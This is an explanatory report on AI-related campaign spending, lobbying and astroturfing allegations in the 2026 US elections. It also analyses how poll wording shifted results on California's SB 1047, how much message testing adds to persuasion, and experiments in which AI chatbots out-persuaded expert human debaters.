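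The main exception was the campaign against Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had written an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Leading the Future's side argued in an early advertisement that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation. This is a real argument about AI policy, and a voter can ask how much the states' laws differ and what it costs a company to comply with several of them.

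*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Bores lost, but he told Sledge that the spending had served "to elevate the issue of AI". Only 5% of the networks' direct spending then went to competitive general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

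It is also hard to find out whom the committees paid. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on political money, alleged that Think Big and American Mission had each sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Both companies had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that over $30 million had gone through new Delaware companies by late October. The complaint is about hiding the firms that make advertisements and contact voters, but if the allegation is right, the same arrangement could hide payments to a firm that tests messages.

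### Buying a following

Build American AI, by contrast, talks about AI all the time. In November 2025 it began a $10 million campaign for uniform national rules. Newsio (2025), reposting a CNBC report, described a memo in which the campaign planned to organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week. Leamer said there was "broad public demand for congressional action". There may have been, but a legislator can't easily tell how many of the callers would have rung without a paid campaign.

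The group then paid for advertisements to build a list of supporters. They asked people to leave their contact details to help America "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Using Google and Meta data, Transformer found that the advertisements had been viewed 10 to 12 million times by the beginning of March 2026 and had cost $500,000 to $600,000. Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, or about one for each dollar spent on the advertisements. The leaders of Leading the Future later put the number close to a million.

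Carson, whose side competes with the group, called the list "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. Transformer was less harsh, judging that the list seems to contain plenty of real people, but that nobody knows how many care about the cause beyond having typed their details into a web page. Some may have misunderstood the cause. One of the group's advertisements told viewers that "Congress must act now", and another asked them to support Trump's call for a national standard. However, its template letter to legislators proposed to "clear away unnecessary regulations", and when Transformer looked, the group had never set out what the national standard should contain. Someone who wanted stricter rules could therefore have signed up and been counted among half a million supporters of looser ones.

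The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase used this tactic earlier when it created the non-profit Stand With Crypto. Few of its members became serious organisers, but their number let the industry talk about what a "crypto voter" wanted instead of what a few executives wanted. A list like this is evidence of what some people will click on, but legislators and reporters may take it to show what voters want.

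Build American AI has also used other people's audiences to spread its message, as ControlAI did with its sponsored videos. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) recounts a May 2026 Wired report in which the journalist Taylor Lorenz found that the group had recruited social media influencers to promote data centres, and that the campaign leaned heavily on the idea of an AI race with China. Such a race doesn't settle whether a town should approve a particular data centre, because the United States might need more computing power than China and still have better places to build it. Followers also tend to trust an influencer they have watched for years, and even a post that named Build American AI as its sponsor wouldn't tell them who had funded the group.

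The network also faces allegations of faking support. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who writes for the outlet Model Republic, alleged in June that Build American AI ran several X accounts under invented identities. Johnston also reported that much of the response to Think Big's posts seemed to come from fake accounts posing as performers on the subscription site OnlyFans. This is weaker evidence against the network, because fake accounts respond to all sorts of posts and their replies don't show who set them up. If the allegation about invented identities is true, it is more serious than anything in the contact-gathering campaign, because the people on that campaign's list are real.

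### The campaign for data centres

By the summer of 2026, opposition to data centres had become a bigger problem for the industry than any safety bill. In a June poll by Echelon Insights, 27% of voters said they would support a data centre in their community, fewer than supported any other project in the survey, including a nuclear power plant.

On 31 August Build American AI announced a campaign of advertising, local organising and research, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group had about $50 million in the bank, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. It also announced another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates for state as well as federal office. The group still talked about leading the world in AI, but now added that construction "must benefit communities first". It praised the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott,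 for requiring companies to pay for their own infrastructure.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, started earlier, and since 2024 it has set up groups in eight states with names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, counted nearly 54 million YouTube views for the groups' advertisements in five states. The coalition's president, Josh Levi, told Jackson and Totoni that the groups represent a range of companies and exist to educate communities about the benefits of data centres.

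Those advertisements claim that across the nation "data centers are paying their own energy costs", which is specific enough to check. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit that campaigns on science and the environment, told Moore that in most cases before regulators the companies were not covering the cost of new power plants. He added that some agreements for transmission lines spread the cost over all consumers. His organisation also has a side in this dispute, and cases that reach regulators may not be typical. But a good number of exceptions would be enough to refute a claim about the whole nation. Build American AI's praise for Abbott's policy is also hard to reconcile with the claim, because Texas would have had little need to insist that data centres pay these costs if they were already doing so everywhere.

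Some campaigns have been less open about where they come from. Jackson and Totoni describe a mailer from Elevate New Mexico, which promoted a data centre that OpenAI and the software company Oracle plan to build in the state. The smiling woman on the front was a stock model, and the group's postal address was in Virginia. New Mexico's ethics commission has sued to make the group register as a lobbyist. In Missouri, a group published an advertisement quoting a county official who said he had never heard of it. Residents therefore can't take a local name and a local-looking face as a sign that neighbours support a project. These tactics don't affect whether the projects would bring in tax revenue, which is often the strongest argument for them in a town short of money.

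### What has the industry learnt from its own tests?

Safety groups have published rankings, scripts and their failed phrases. The industry's committees have published much less, so most evidence about what they have learnt is indirect.

Leading the Future has published a poll of 1,000 registered voters, which RMG Research conducted for the group in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). In the poll, 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one, and Republicans were more hopeful than average. The poll did not compare messages. The group believes that people become less fearful of AI as they use it more, which may be why it talks about everyday uses and economic benefits.

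Build American AI could have used its contact-gathering advertisements as a test. It tried appeals based on China, jobs, Trump and state-by-state rules, and each sign-up showed which appeal had worked on somebody. A group that compared the cost per sign-up for each version could soon rank the appeals by what people did rather than what they said they preferred. The ranking would have the same weakness as a video creator's count of clicks, because leaving an email address requires very little conviction.

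Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI chief executives and Republicans were saying in private that they could not find a compelling message to shift opinion on data centres fast enough. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told Axios that companies have to turn up and answer local people's questions about electricity and water with specifics. Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it has or plans data centres. Unlike a slogan, an offer of money gives residents a benefit that a town can put a figure on before deciding.

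The pollster Adam Carlson, whom Common Dreams quotes, thought such efforts would have worked better before the backlash than in response to it. If he is right, the industry's problem may have been timing rather than wording. Either way, the executives' complaint suggests that message testing has limits, since these companies could afford as much research as they liked and still did not find a message that did what they wanted.

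### Adding up the money

Reported totals for AI spending in the 2026 elections range from about $40 million to well over $100 million, mainly because they count different things. Transformer's *About This Tracker* defines what the most detailed count includes. Transformer's staff list committees with known ties to the AI industry and add up their independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against federal candidates without coordinating with them. The tracker records transfers between committees separately. Otherwise the $20 million that Leading the Future gave Think Big would be counted twice, first as a transfer and again when Think Big bought advertisements.

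Other totals cover different dates or committees. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, cites a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds up gifts rather than spending, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports the amount Leading the Future said it had raised.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
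|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures in federal races to 6 November 2026: $27.9 million from the pro-industry side, $44.4 million from safety and populist committees | Gage, from Transformer's tracker |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $43.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races to mid-July 2026 | WYSU, from OpenSecrets |
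| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits, published September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $140 million | Funds that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026 | Axios |

The total is uncertain even under the narrowest definition. In early September, Moore put the independent expenditures of Leading the Future's affiliates at more than $28 million, already above the tracker's figure of $27.9 million for the whole pro-industry side two months later. Gage also notes that the network's spending on one Senate candidate in South Carolina came to $3.2 million in federal records and $4.8 million in press reports. The tracker's figure is therefore probably too low. The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million is too high if read as election spending. The Center describes the donors as trying to elect candidates,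 but its total includes money from Anthropic, which barred its gifts from that use.

Adding cryptocurrency committees makes the total much larger. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) lists one, Defend American Jobs, with $72.5 million in general election races, slightly more than all the AI committees in the tracker spent over the whole campaign. There is some reason to group the two industries. The Intercept (2026) points out that Andreessen Horowitz also helps fund Fairshake, and that both industries divide their committees by party. But a combined total doesn't show how much anyone spent because of AI.

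By the tracker's count, the side calling for safeguards outspent the industry by about 60% on federal candidates. The count leaves out Meta's committees for state elections, Build American AI's issue advertising, the Data Center Coalition's videos and Public First Action's educational work. It also leaves out the Innovation Council, a group led by a former Trump aide that planned a $100 million effort to promote Trump's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). The best available count therefore omits much of the money spent on arguments about AI, and a good deal of the money it includes paid for advertisements that never mentioned AI.

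## How far can the wording of a poll move the answer?

The writer of a poll question has a lot of influence over the answer, and the polling on a Californian bill is an unusually clear example. The bill's supporters and opponents each polled on it in the summer of 2024, and then one person from each side wrote a question together.

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that failed to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

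### Five polls on one bill

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,000 Californians on 9 July. The questionnaire, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. Respondents then read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents feared "red tape" and companies leaving the state. Support was 59%, with 20% against, and AIPI called this a "decisive public mandate" in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. AIPI polled another 1,000 voters on 4 and 5 August and reported 65% in support and 25% against in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*.

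Within a week, the firm Bold Decision was polling 1,005 likely voters. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, later publicised the poll. Rosenblatt's (2024) memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, contains the full wording. Respondents read that the bill would create an agency to decide how AI models can be developed, and that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people expected such rules to drive investment and jobs out of California. They read no argument for the bill and nothing connecting it to safety. Only 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

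Supporters also used a one-sided question. It described companies testing powerful systems and adding "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid, and it left out the opponents' case. In May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support for the bill as described among 800 likely voters in the state. In September, the Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used almost the same wording with 1,136 registered voters across the country and found 78% in support and 12% opposed. Organisations co-sponsoring the bill paid for both polls.

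Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, wrote the last question jointly with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill. Their question, described in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, listed the bill's main provisions, including audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in a few companies by harming open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify), followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of 1,018 likely California voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

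Net support, in the last column below, is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Arguments given to them | Support–oppose | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | For and against | 59–20 | +39 |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | For and against | 65–25 | +40 |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Against only | 28–46 | −18 |
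| Economic Security Project, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | For only | 78–12 | +66 |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | For and against, in agreed words | 62–25 | +37 |

The two August polls are 58 points apart in net support. With samples of this size, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points. The bill didn't change between the two polls, since its author amended it only on 15 August. Limiting a sample to likely voters could shift the result somewhat, but hardly by this much. As a check on this, the supporters' one-sided question got 77% and 78% from different populations four months apart. So the wording, together with the questions that came before it, is by far the best explanation for the gap.

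Those earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Just before asking about the bill, Bold Decision told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. People who have just said that leadership is important will probably be less keen on a bill when they then read that it might drive companies away.

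Colson and Ball kept the supporters' argument almost as AIPI had worded it in July and gave the opponents a more serious one, but the joint result was within three points of AIPI's own and net support barely moved. This suggests that AIPI hadn't won its majorities by making the other side sound silly. It doesn't prove that AIPI's wording was fair, because sampling error could easily mask a bias of several points. The amendments also came between AIPI's first two polls and the joint one. If they made the bill more popular, they could have cancelled out the effect of a fairer question, although most respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond what they had just read.

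### What each side said about the other's questions

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question was "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen, about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign call disguised as a survey, made to spread a message by callers who don't care about the answers. Bold Decision collected and reported answers, so Wiener was using the term loosely, for a poll worded to produce a wanted result. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill agreed that the question was badly biased, and was surprised that it had produced only 46% opposition.

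The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. But the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so "small startup companies" was misleading. It also covered companies that spent over $10 million adapting such a model, which might include a well-funded start-up, but few people would call that company small. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) identified several provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including the range of developers covered.

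Opponents dismissed the polls showing support as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had run or commissioned them. They had some reason for suspicion. AIPI describes its core mission as being "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI, so it had a result in mind before it began polling. Its July question also included the opponents' complaint that supporters were "fear mongering". This attack on the supporters' motives may have made the opponents seem less sympathetic than if the question had mentioned only their worry about open-source developers.

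AIPI's figures also seemed to show growing support. A third poll, in late August, found 70% support, and an article in The Guardian later described majorities that "rose over time". Between July and early August, though, fewer people said they were unsure, and opposition rose nearly as much as support, so net support rose by only one point. The joint poll then put support at 62%, below both August figures.

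### How firm were these opinions?

The same people gave different answers within a single poll, and an advocate could truthfully report any of them. In AIPI's July survey, 74% supported and 5% opposed requiring safety measures for advanced AI when the question named that provision and gave no counterargument. Support for the whole bill was 59% when the question gave arguments from both sides. When AIPI asked whether state legislators should vote for the bill, 47% said yes, 15% said no and 38% weren't sure.

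Results in the joint poll varied in much the same way. Respondents who read a longer set of arguments sided with the supporters by 54% to 28%. When they also read which public figures were on each side, including Elon Musk in favour and Nancy Pelosi against, the supporters' lead narrowed to 15 points (48% to 33%), compared with 37 points on the opening question. Both sides had agreed on all of the wording.

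The answer options a poll offers also affect its result. The Economic Security Project's first question let people say they were not sure, and 10% did. Its next question, on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, had no such option, and 80% chose sign and 20% reject. Support rose by two points and opposition by eight, so most of the undecided may have leaned against the bill when they had to choose.

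These polls measured reactions to a description that takes a minute to read, which is far from informed opinion about a bill. None of the questions in the table included the objection the governor relied on, so the polls don't show whether voters would have rejected it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill regulated models by their size and cost whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Deliberative polls try to measure more informed opinion by having people study and discuss proposals before they answer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* did this in October 2025 with 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado, whom it compared with control groups, but it covered Colorado's law on automated decisions, not SB 1047.

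The general idea of mandatory testing does seem popular in California. Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults there the following summer and found they wanted the government to require safety tests of the most advanced systems. Carnegie California wasn't campaigning for a bill, although the president of its parent organisation had helped write the state report behind SB 53.

### Optimists, pessimists and the national standard

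A large gap can also appear between questions that don't concern a disputed bill. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a 2026 report by a firm that tests messages for Democrats, shows two questions about optimism on one slide. A single source line for both cites 8,559 people surveyed between 22 and 25 January. When asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, a net optimism of −21 points. When asked about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic, a net of +3.

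The wording is one explanation, since a person can expect AI to develop impressively and still think it will be bad for society. The answer options may be another. The published answers to the question about society add up to only 86%, so about 14% of people gave an answer that the slide leaves out, perhaps a neutral one, which would have let people with mixed feelings avoid choosing a side.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology think tank, accuses Blue Rose of burying the balanced 44–41 result and leading with the finding that 69% thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both figures are on the same slide. ITIF says the 44–41 split reflects "actual public sentiment" but doesn't mention the 18–39 split beside it, so it is being selective too. Its criticism of another question is stronger. That question made people choose between helping workers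 who lose their jobs and letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs", which left no good answer for someone who thinks new technology eventually helps most workers.

Pollsters can get conflicting headlines for similar reasons. In 2025 Ipsos found Americans about evenly split on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited by it. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* repeated one of these polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they had different things in mind when they read "AI".

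Polls on whether states should regulate AI have the same problem. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), from a lobby group of technology executives, reported that 75% of voters wanted a single national AI policy. In a November questionnaire, TechNet (2025) asked how concerning it was that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race. Immediately afterwards, it asked whether people agreed that a single national standard was important, and included a reason to agree in the question. That month, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) found that 57% opposed and 19% supported Congress using a military spending bill to block state rules. Both findings could be right, because many people might like one national standard but dislike that way of getting it.

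Wording doesn't always matter this much. In a direct test in April 2023, YouGov divided respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no argument, 61% with an argument in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides. However, no group read only the case against a pause, and the Chamber's question on SB 1047 suggests that doing so might have shifted support more.

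### Agreeing on the question first

A listener who distrusts a poll's sponsor will find it very hard to know how much to discount the result. If the joint poll is the best available measure of opinion on SB 1047, averaging AIPI's August result with the Chamber's would have put net support at +11, which is 26 points too low. Halving AIPI's lead would have given a figure 17 points too low. Both sponsors had an interest in the outcome, yet AIPI's figure needed a correction of about 3 points and the Chamber's about 55.

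Agreeing on the wording in advance avoids the guesswork. Neither side knows the result yet, so each has reason to object to any phrase that might hurt it. Each also knows its own best arguments better than a neutral pollster would. Ball could insist on the point about open-source AI, and Colson could refuse a line about bureaucrats. Afterwards, neither could easily complain that the question was rigged. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *SB 1047* calls the poll an adversarial collaboration, a term for research that opponents design together.

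The method is limited because Ball was only one critic and the Chamber had not agreed to anything. Agreeing on the wording also doesn't settle which result goes in the headline. AIPI's announcement led with "2.5x more voters" in support, which came from the opening question. The question that named public figures gave a ratio of about 1.5. A stricter agreement would name the main question beforehand and commit both sides to publishing the results, whatever they were.

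Any check on a poll's wording would have to cover its sample as well. In March 2026, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, Public First Action's poll put Alex Bores first in his New York primary with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%. A poll for one of Bores's rivals also had him at 11%. A question about which candidate people support leaves less room for slanted wording, so the gap may have come from whom the pollsters reached or when they asked.

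Some news organisations already use a form of this safeguard in their polls. In May, a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters that included questions on AI. This arrangement should catch wording that favours one party, but people within each party also disagree about AI, and two firms with the same client have less reason to argue over wording than Colson and Ball did.

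When there is no joint poll, a reader can still look up the question and ask whether the other side would have accepted it. The Chamber's question clearly fails that test, but its figures appeared in Politico's California newsletter before the Chamber published the full results.

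## How much more persuasive does testing make a message?

Testing several advertisements and running the best one might make a campaign's advertising a third to a half more persuasive. But an ordinary advertisement changes few minds, so the gain is roughly one percentage point in a survey and far less in real life. If testing persuades so few extra people, it gives a listener little reason to distrust a message they find persuasive.

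The best evidence comes from campaigns' own tests. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 randomised message experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Each respondent watched either one of the advertisements or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had every Swayable experiment of this kind, so no campaign could keep its failures out of the results. Several of them have a financial interest in Swayable, which matters because the paper concludes that testing is good value, but the academics on the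 team analysed the data independently.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad on vote choice (points) | Spread of true effects (points) | Respondents per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 479 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 348 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 717 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects, estimated after correcting for chance variation in the tests. The article gives the 2018 figure as 1.5, but the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4. If the effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the 2018 advertisements moved viewers by between 0.9 and 3.7 points. The estimate for the lesser races of 2020 is uncertain, and the advertisements in that group may have been almost equally effective.

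Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found much the same in the 2016 presidential election. They ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people, testing 49 advertisements as the campaigns and their allies released them. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The researchers estimated the spread of true effects at 2 points, more than Hewitt and colleagues found in any of their groups, but couldn't rule out that every advertisement worked equally well. The Swayable archive is much larger and gives a more reliable estimate.

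### The gain from picking the best

Suppose a campaign tests *n* advertisements and runs the one with the highest score. The advertisements' true effects have a standard deviation of *s*. The campaign shows each advertisement to a limited number of people, so each score is the true effect plus a random error with a standard deviation of *t*. The scores therefore vary more than the true effects do, with a standard deviation of √(s² + t²).

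On average, the best of *n* scores will beat the average score by √(s² + t²) × Eₙ. Here Eₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for twenty. But only part of the winner's lead is real. True differences account for a share s²/(s² + t²) of the variation in scores, and on average the same share of the winner's lead reflects a true difference. Multiplying the lead by that share gives the formula:

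expected gain = s²/√(s² + t²) × Eₙ

In the 2018 experiments, *s* was 1.4 and each advertisement had about 479 respondents. Answers on a scale from 0 to 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50, so the error in an advertisement's average score was at most about 50/√479, or 2.3 points. (Error in the comparison group shifts every advertisement's score equally and doesn't affect which one wins.) With five advertisements and that maximum error, the expected gain is 1.4²/√(1.4² + 2.3²) × 1.16, or 0.8 points. With no error, it would be 1.4 × 1.16, or 1.6 points, so the expected gain from a real test should be between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

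| Ads tested | Winner's true effect, noisy test | Winner's true effect, perfect test | Winner's score in the noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

So a noisy test of five advertisements makes the one that airs more than a third more persuasive. Testing twenty instead of five adds only about another half a point, and making the extra fifteen would cost $225,000 at the $15,000 per advertisement that Hewitt and colleagues assume. The 2018 elections are also the most favourable case for testing. With the spread in persuasiveness that Hewitt and colleagues found for the 2020 presidential race, even a perfect test of five advertisements would add less than 0.4 points.

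If points on the table's scale correspond roughly to people, the winner of the noisy five-way test persuades about 31 viewers in a thousand, and an average advertisement from the same campaign would have persuaded 23 of them anyway. Testing therefore accounts for about a quarter of the winner's effect. Professionals also designed the average advertisement to persuade, so a listener may have good reasons to be wary of it, but those reasons would apply equally to a campaign that had never run a test.

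The last column shows that a winning message's score tends to overstate its effect. On average, the top advertisement of five scores 5.4, although its true effect is 3.1. An advertisement usually comes first both because it is better than average and because it was lucky in its respondents, and that luck won't recur when the campaign airs it. The *Economist* item that came top in the Existential Risk Observatory's small follow-up study, for example, would probably do less well if the Observatory repeated the test.

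The formula also assumes that the test measures persuasion, but MaxDiff doesn't. More generally, the gain is *r* × *s* × Eₙ, where *r* is the correlation between the messages' scores and their true effects. In the noisy 2018 example, *r* is about 0.5. If MaxDiff scores correlated at 0.2 with persuasion, choosing the best of twenty messages with the same spread would add only half a point.

### Could professionals pick the winner without a test?

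A campaign that doesn't test still has to choose a message. If its staff could tell from experience which message was most persuasive, an untested message would be as optimised as a tested one, and testing would hardly matter to a listener.

Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for features that academics and consultants consider important, such as its tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it gave new facts. Few of these features predicted success reliably, and features that worked in the 2018 races often failed in 2020. Only pushiness, meaning how bluntly an advertisement told viewers what to think, had a consistent effect, and only on how favourably people viewed the candidate in 2020, not on how they intended to vote. According to the errata, the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice,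 depending on the election.

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 political issues. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Practitioners with more experience or expertise in an issue didn't predict better either.

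Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade, and 91% had helped to develop political messages. The sample leaned heavily towards Democrats (72%), but that seems unlikely to explain such a poor result. The messages came from real campaigns. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) gives the example of a Marijuana Policy Project appeal that cited a Gallup poll showing 66% support for legal cannabis. The practitioners were therefore choosing among messages that other professionals had already thought good enough to use, and they might do better at weeding out hopeless ones.

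An experienced consultant's guesses have an *r* close to zero in the formula, so a campaign that relies on them does hardly any better than one that picks from its drafts at random. Weiss-Blatt is right to the extent that proper experiments let an advocacy group select messages better than intuition would. That advantage doesn't seem to last from one election to the next, although Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' data and found that policy advertisements which won a first test tended to do better again six months later. But a general rule such as "lead with jobs" resembles the theories that failed to carry over from 2018 to 2020, and advocates who adopted it because of a survey in October 2025 would be wise to test it again.

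### Would messages about AI vary more?

Most of these figures come from advertisements for candidates, and party loyalty makes votes hard to shift. People have had less time to form views on AI policy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that effects on policy opinions can be larger. Conversations with a chatbot about British political issues were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message by the same AI model, with gaps of 2.9 and 3.6 points respectively. This implies that the written message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, three times as much as the average 2018 advertisement.

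Hewitt and colleagues found that the spread between advertisements was on average about half the size of the effect. If that ratio also held for messages on AI policy with an average effect of 7 points, the spread would be 3.5 points, and a perfect test of five messages would add about 4 points. This guess is probably high, because real tests are noisy. The ratio has some support outside elections. Hewitt and colleagues cite a trial of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination, which raised uptake by 1 to 3 points, so the best message there was also clearly more effective than a typical one, though not vastly so.

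### What is left outside the survey

Survey respondents watch an advertisement because a researcher shows it to them, and they answer questions straight afterwards, whereas real viewers get distracted by their phones and vote weeks later. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that effects in the less prominent 2020 races were about 100 times larger in surveys than in the field (1.51 points against 0.015). They assumed that differences between advertisements shrink by the same proportion, though they say nobody has properly tested this. If they are right, the 0.8-point advantage from testing five advertisements would shrink to less than a hundredth of a point.

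Such a tiny gain can still be worth paying for if a campaign reaches millions of people. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns using an estimate that $200 of untested television advertising gains one vote. Testing gained 1,581 more votes for a campaign with a $1 million budget, and 15,197 more for one with $5 million, on top of the 25,000 the larger campaign expected without testing. The best strategy was to spend about 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing extra advertisements. Richer campaigns gained more because they could afford better tests and could show the best advertisement to more people.

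The AI networks, with tens of millions of dollars each, are well placed to benefit from testing, but small groups are not. The Campaign for AI Safety's balance of $2,073.24 would have paid for about 830 respondents at the $2.50 each that Hewitt and colleagues assume. At the 2018 sample sizes, that is enough to test one advertisement against a comparison group, but not to choose between advertisements.

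Reach usually matters more than wording. One sponsored video got ControlAI about 200 times the views of its own channel, whereas a good test might make a video 50% more persuasive. Hearing the same argument about AI everywhere is therefore probably a better sign of its backers' funding than of how well it did in tests.

### Are AI persuaders a bigger worry than tested messages?

Conversation with an AI system moves opinion much further than a tested advertisement does, at least in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted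 with an AI about something non-political.

One group of persuaders was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the issues, had spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI models also moved opinion by 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7p more.

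The researchers traced the AI's advantage mainly to speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared, although by then the debaters had also practised against the AI that beat them. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

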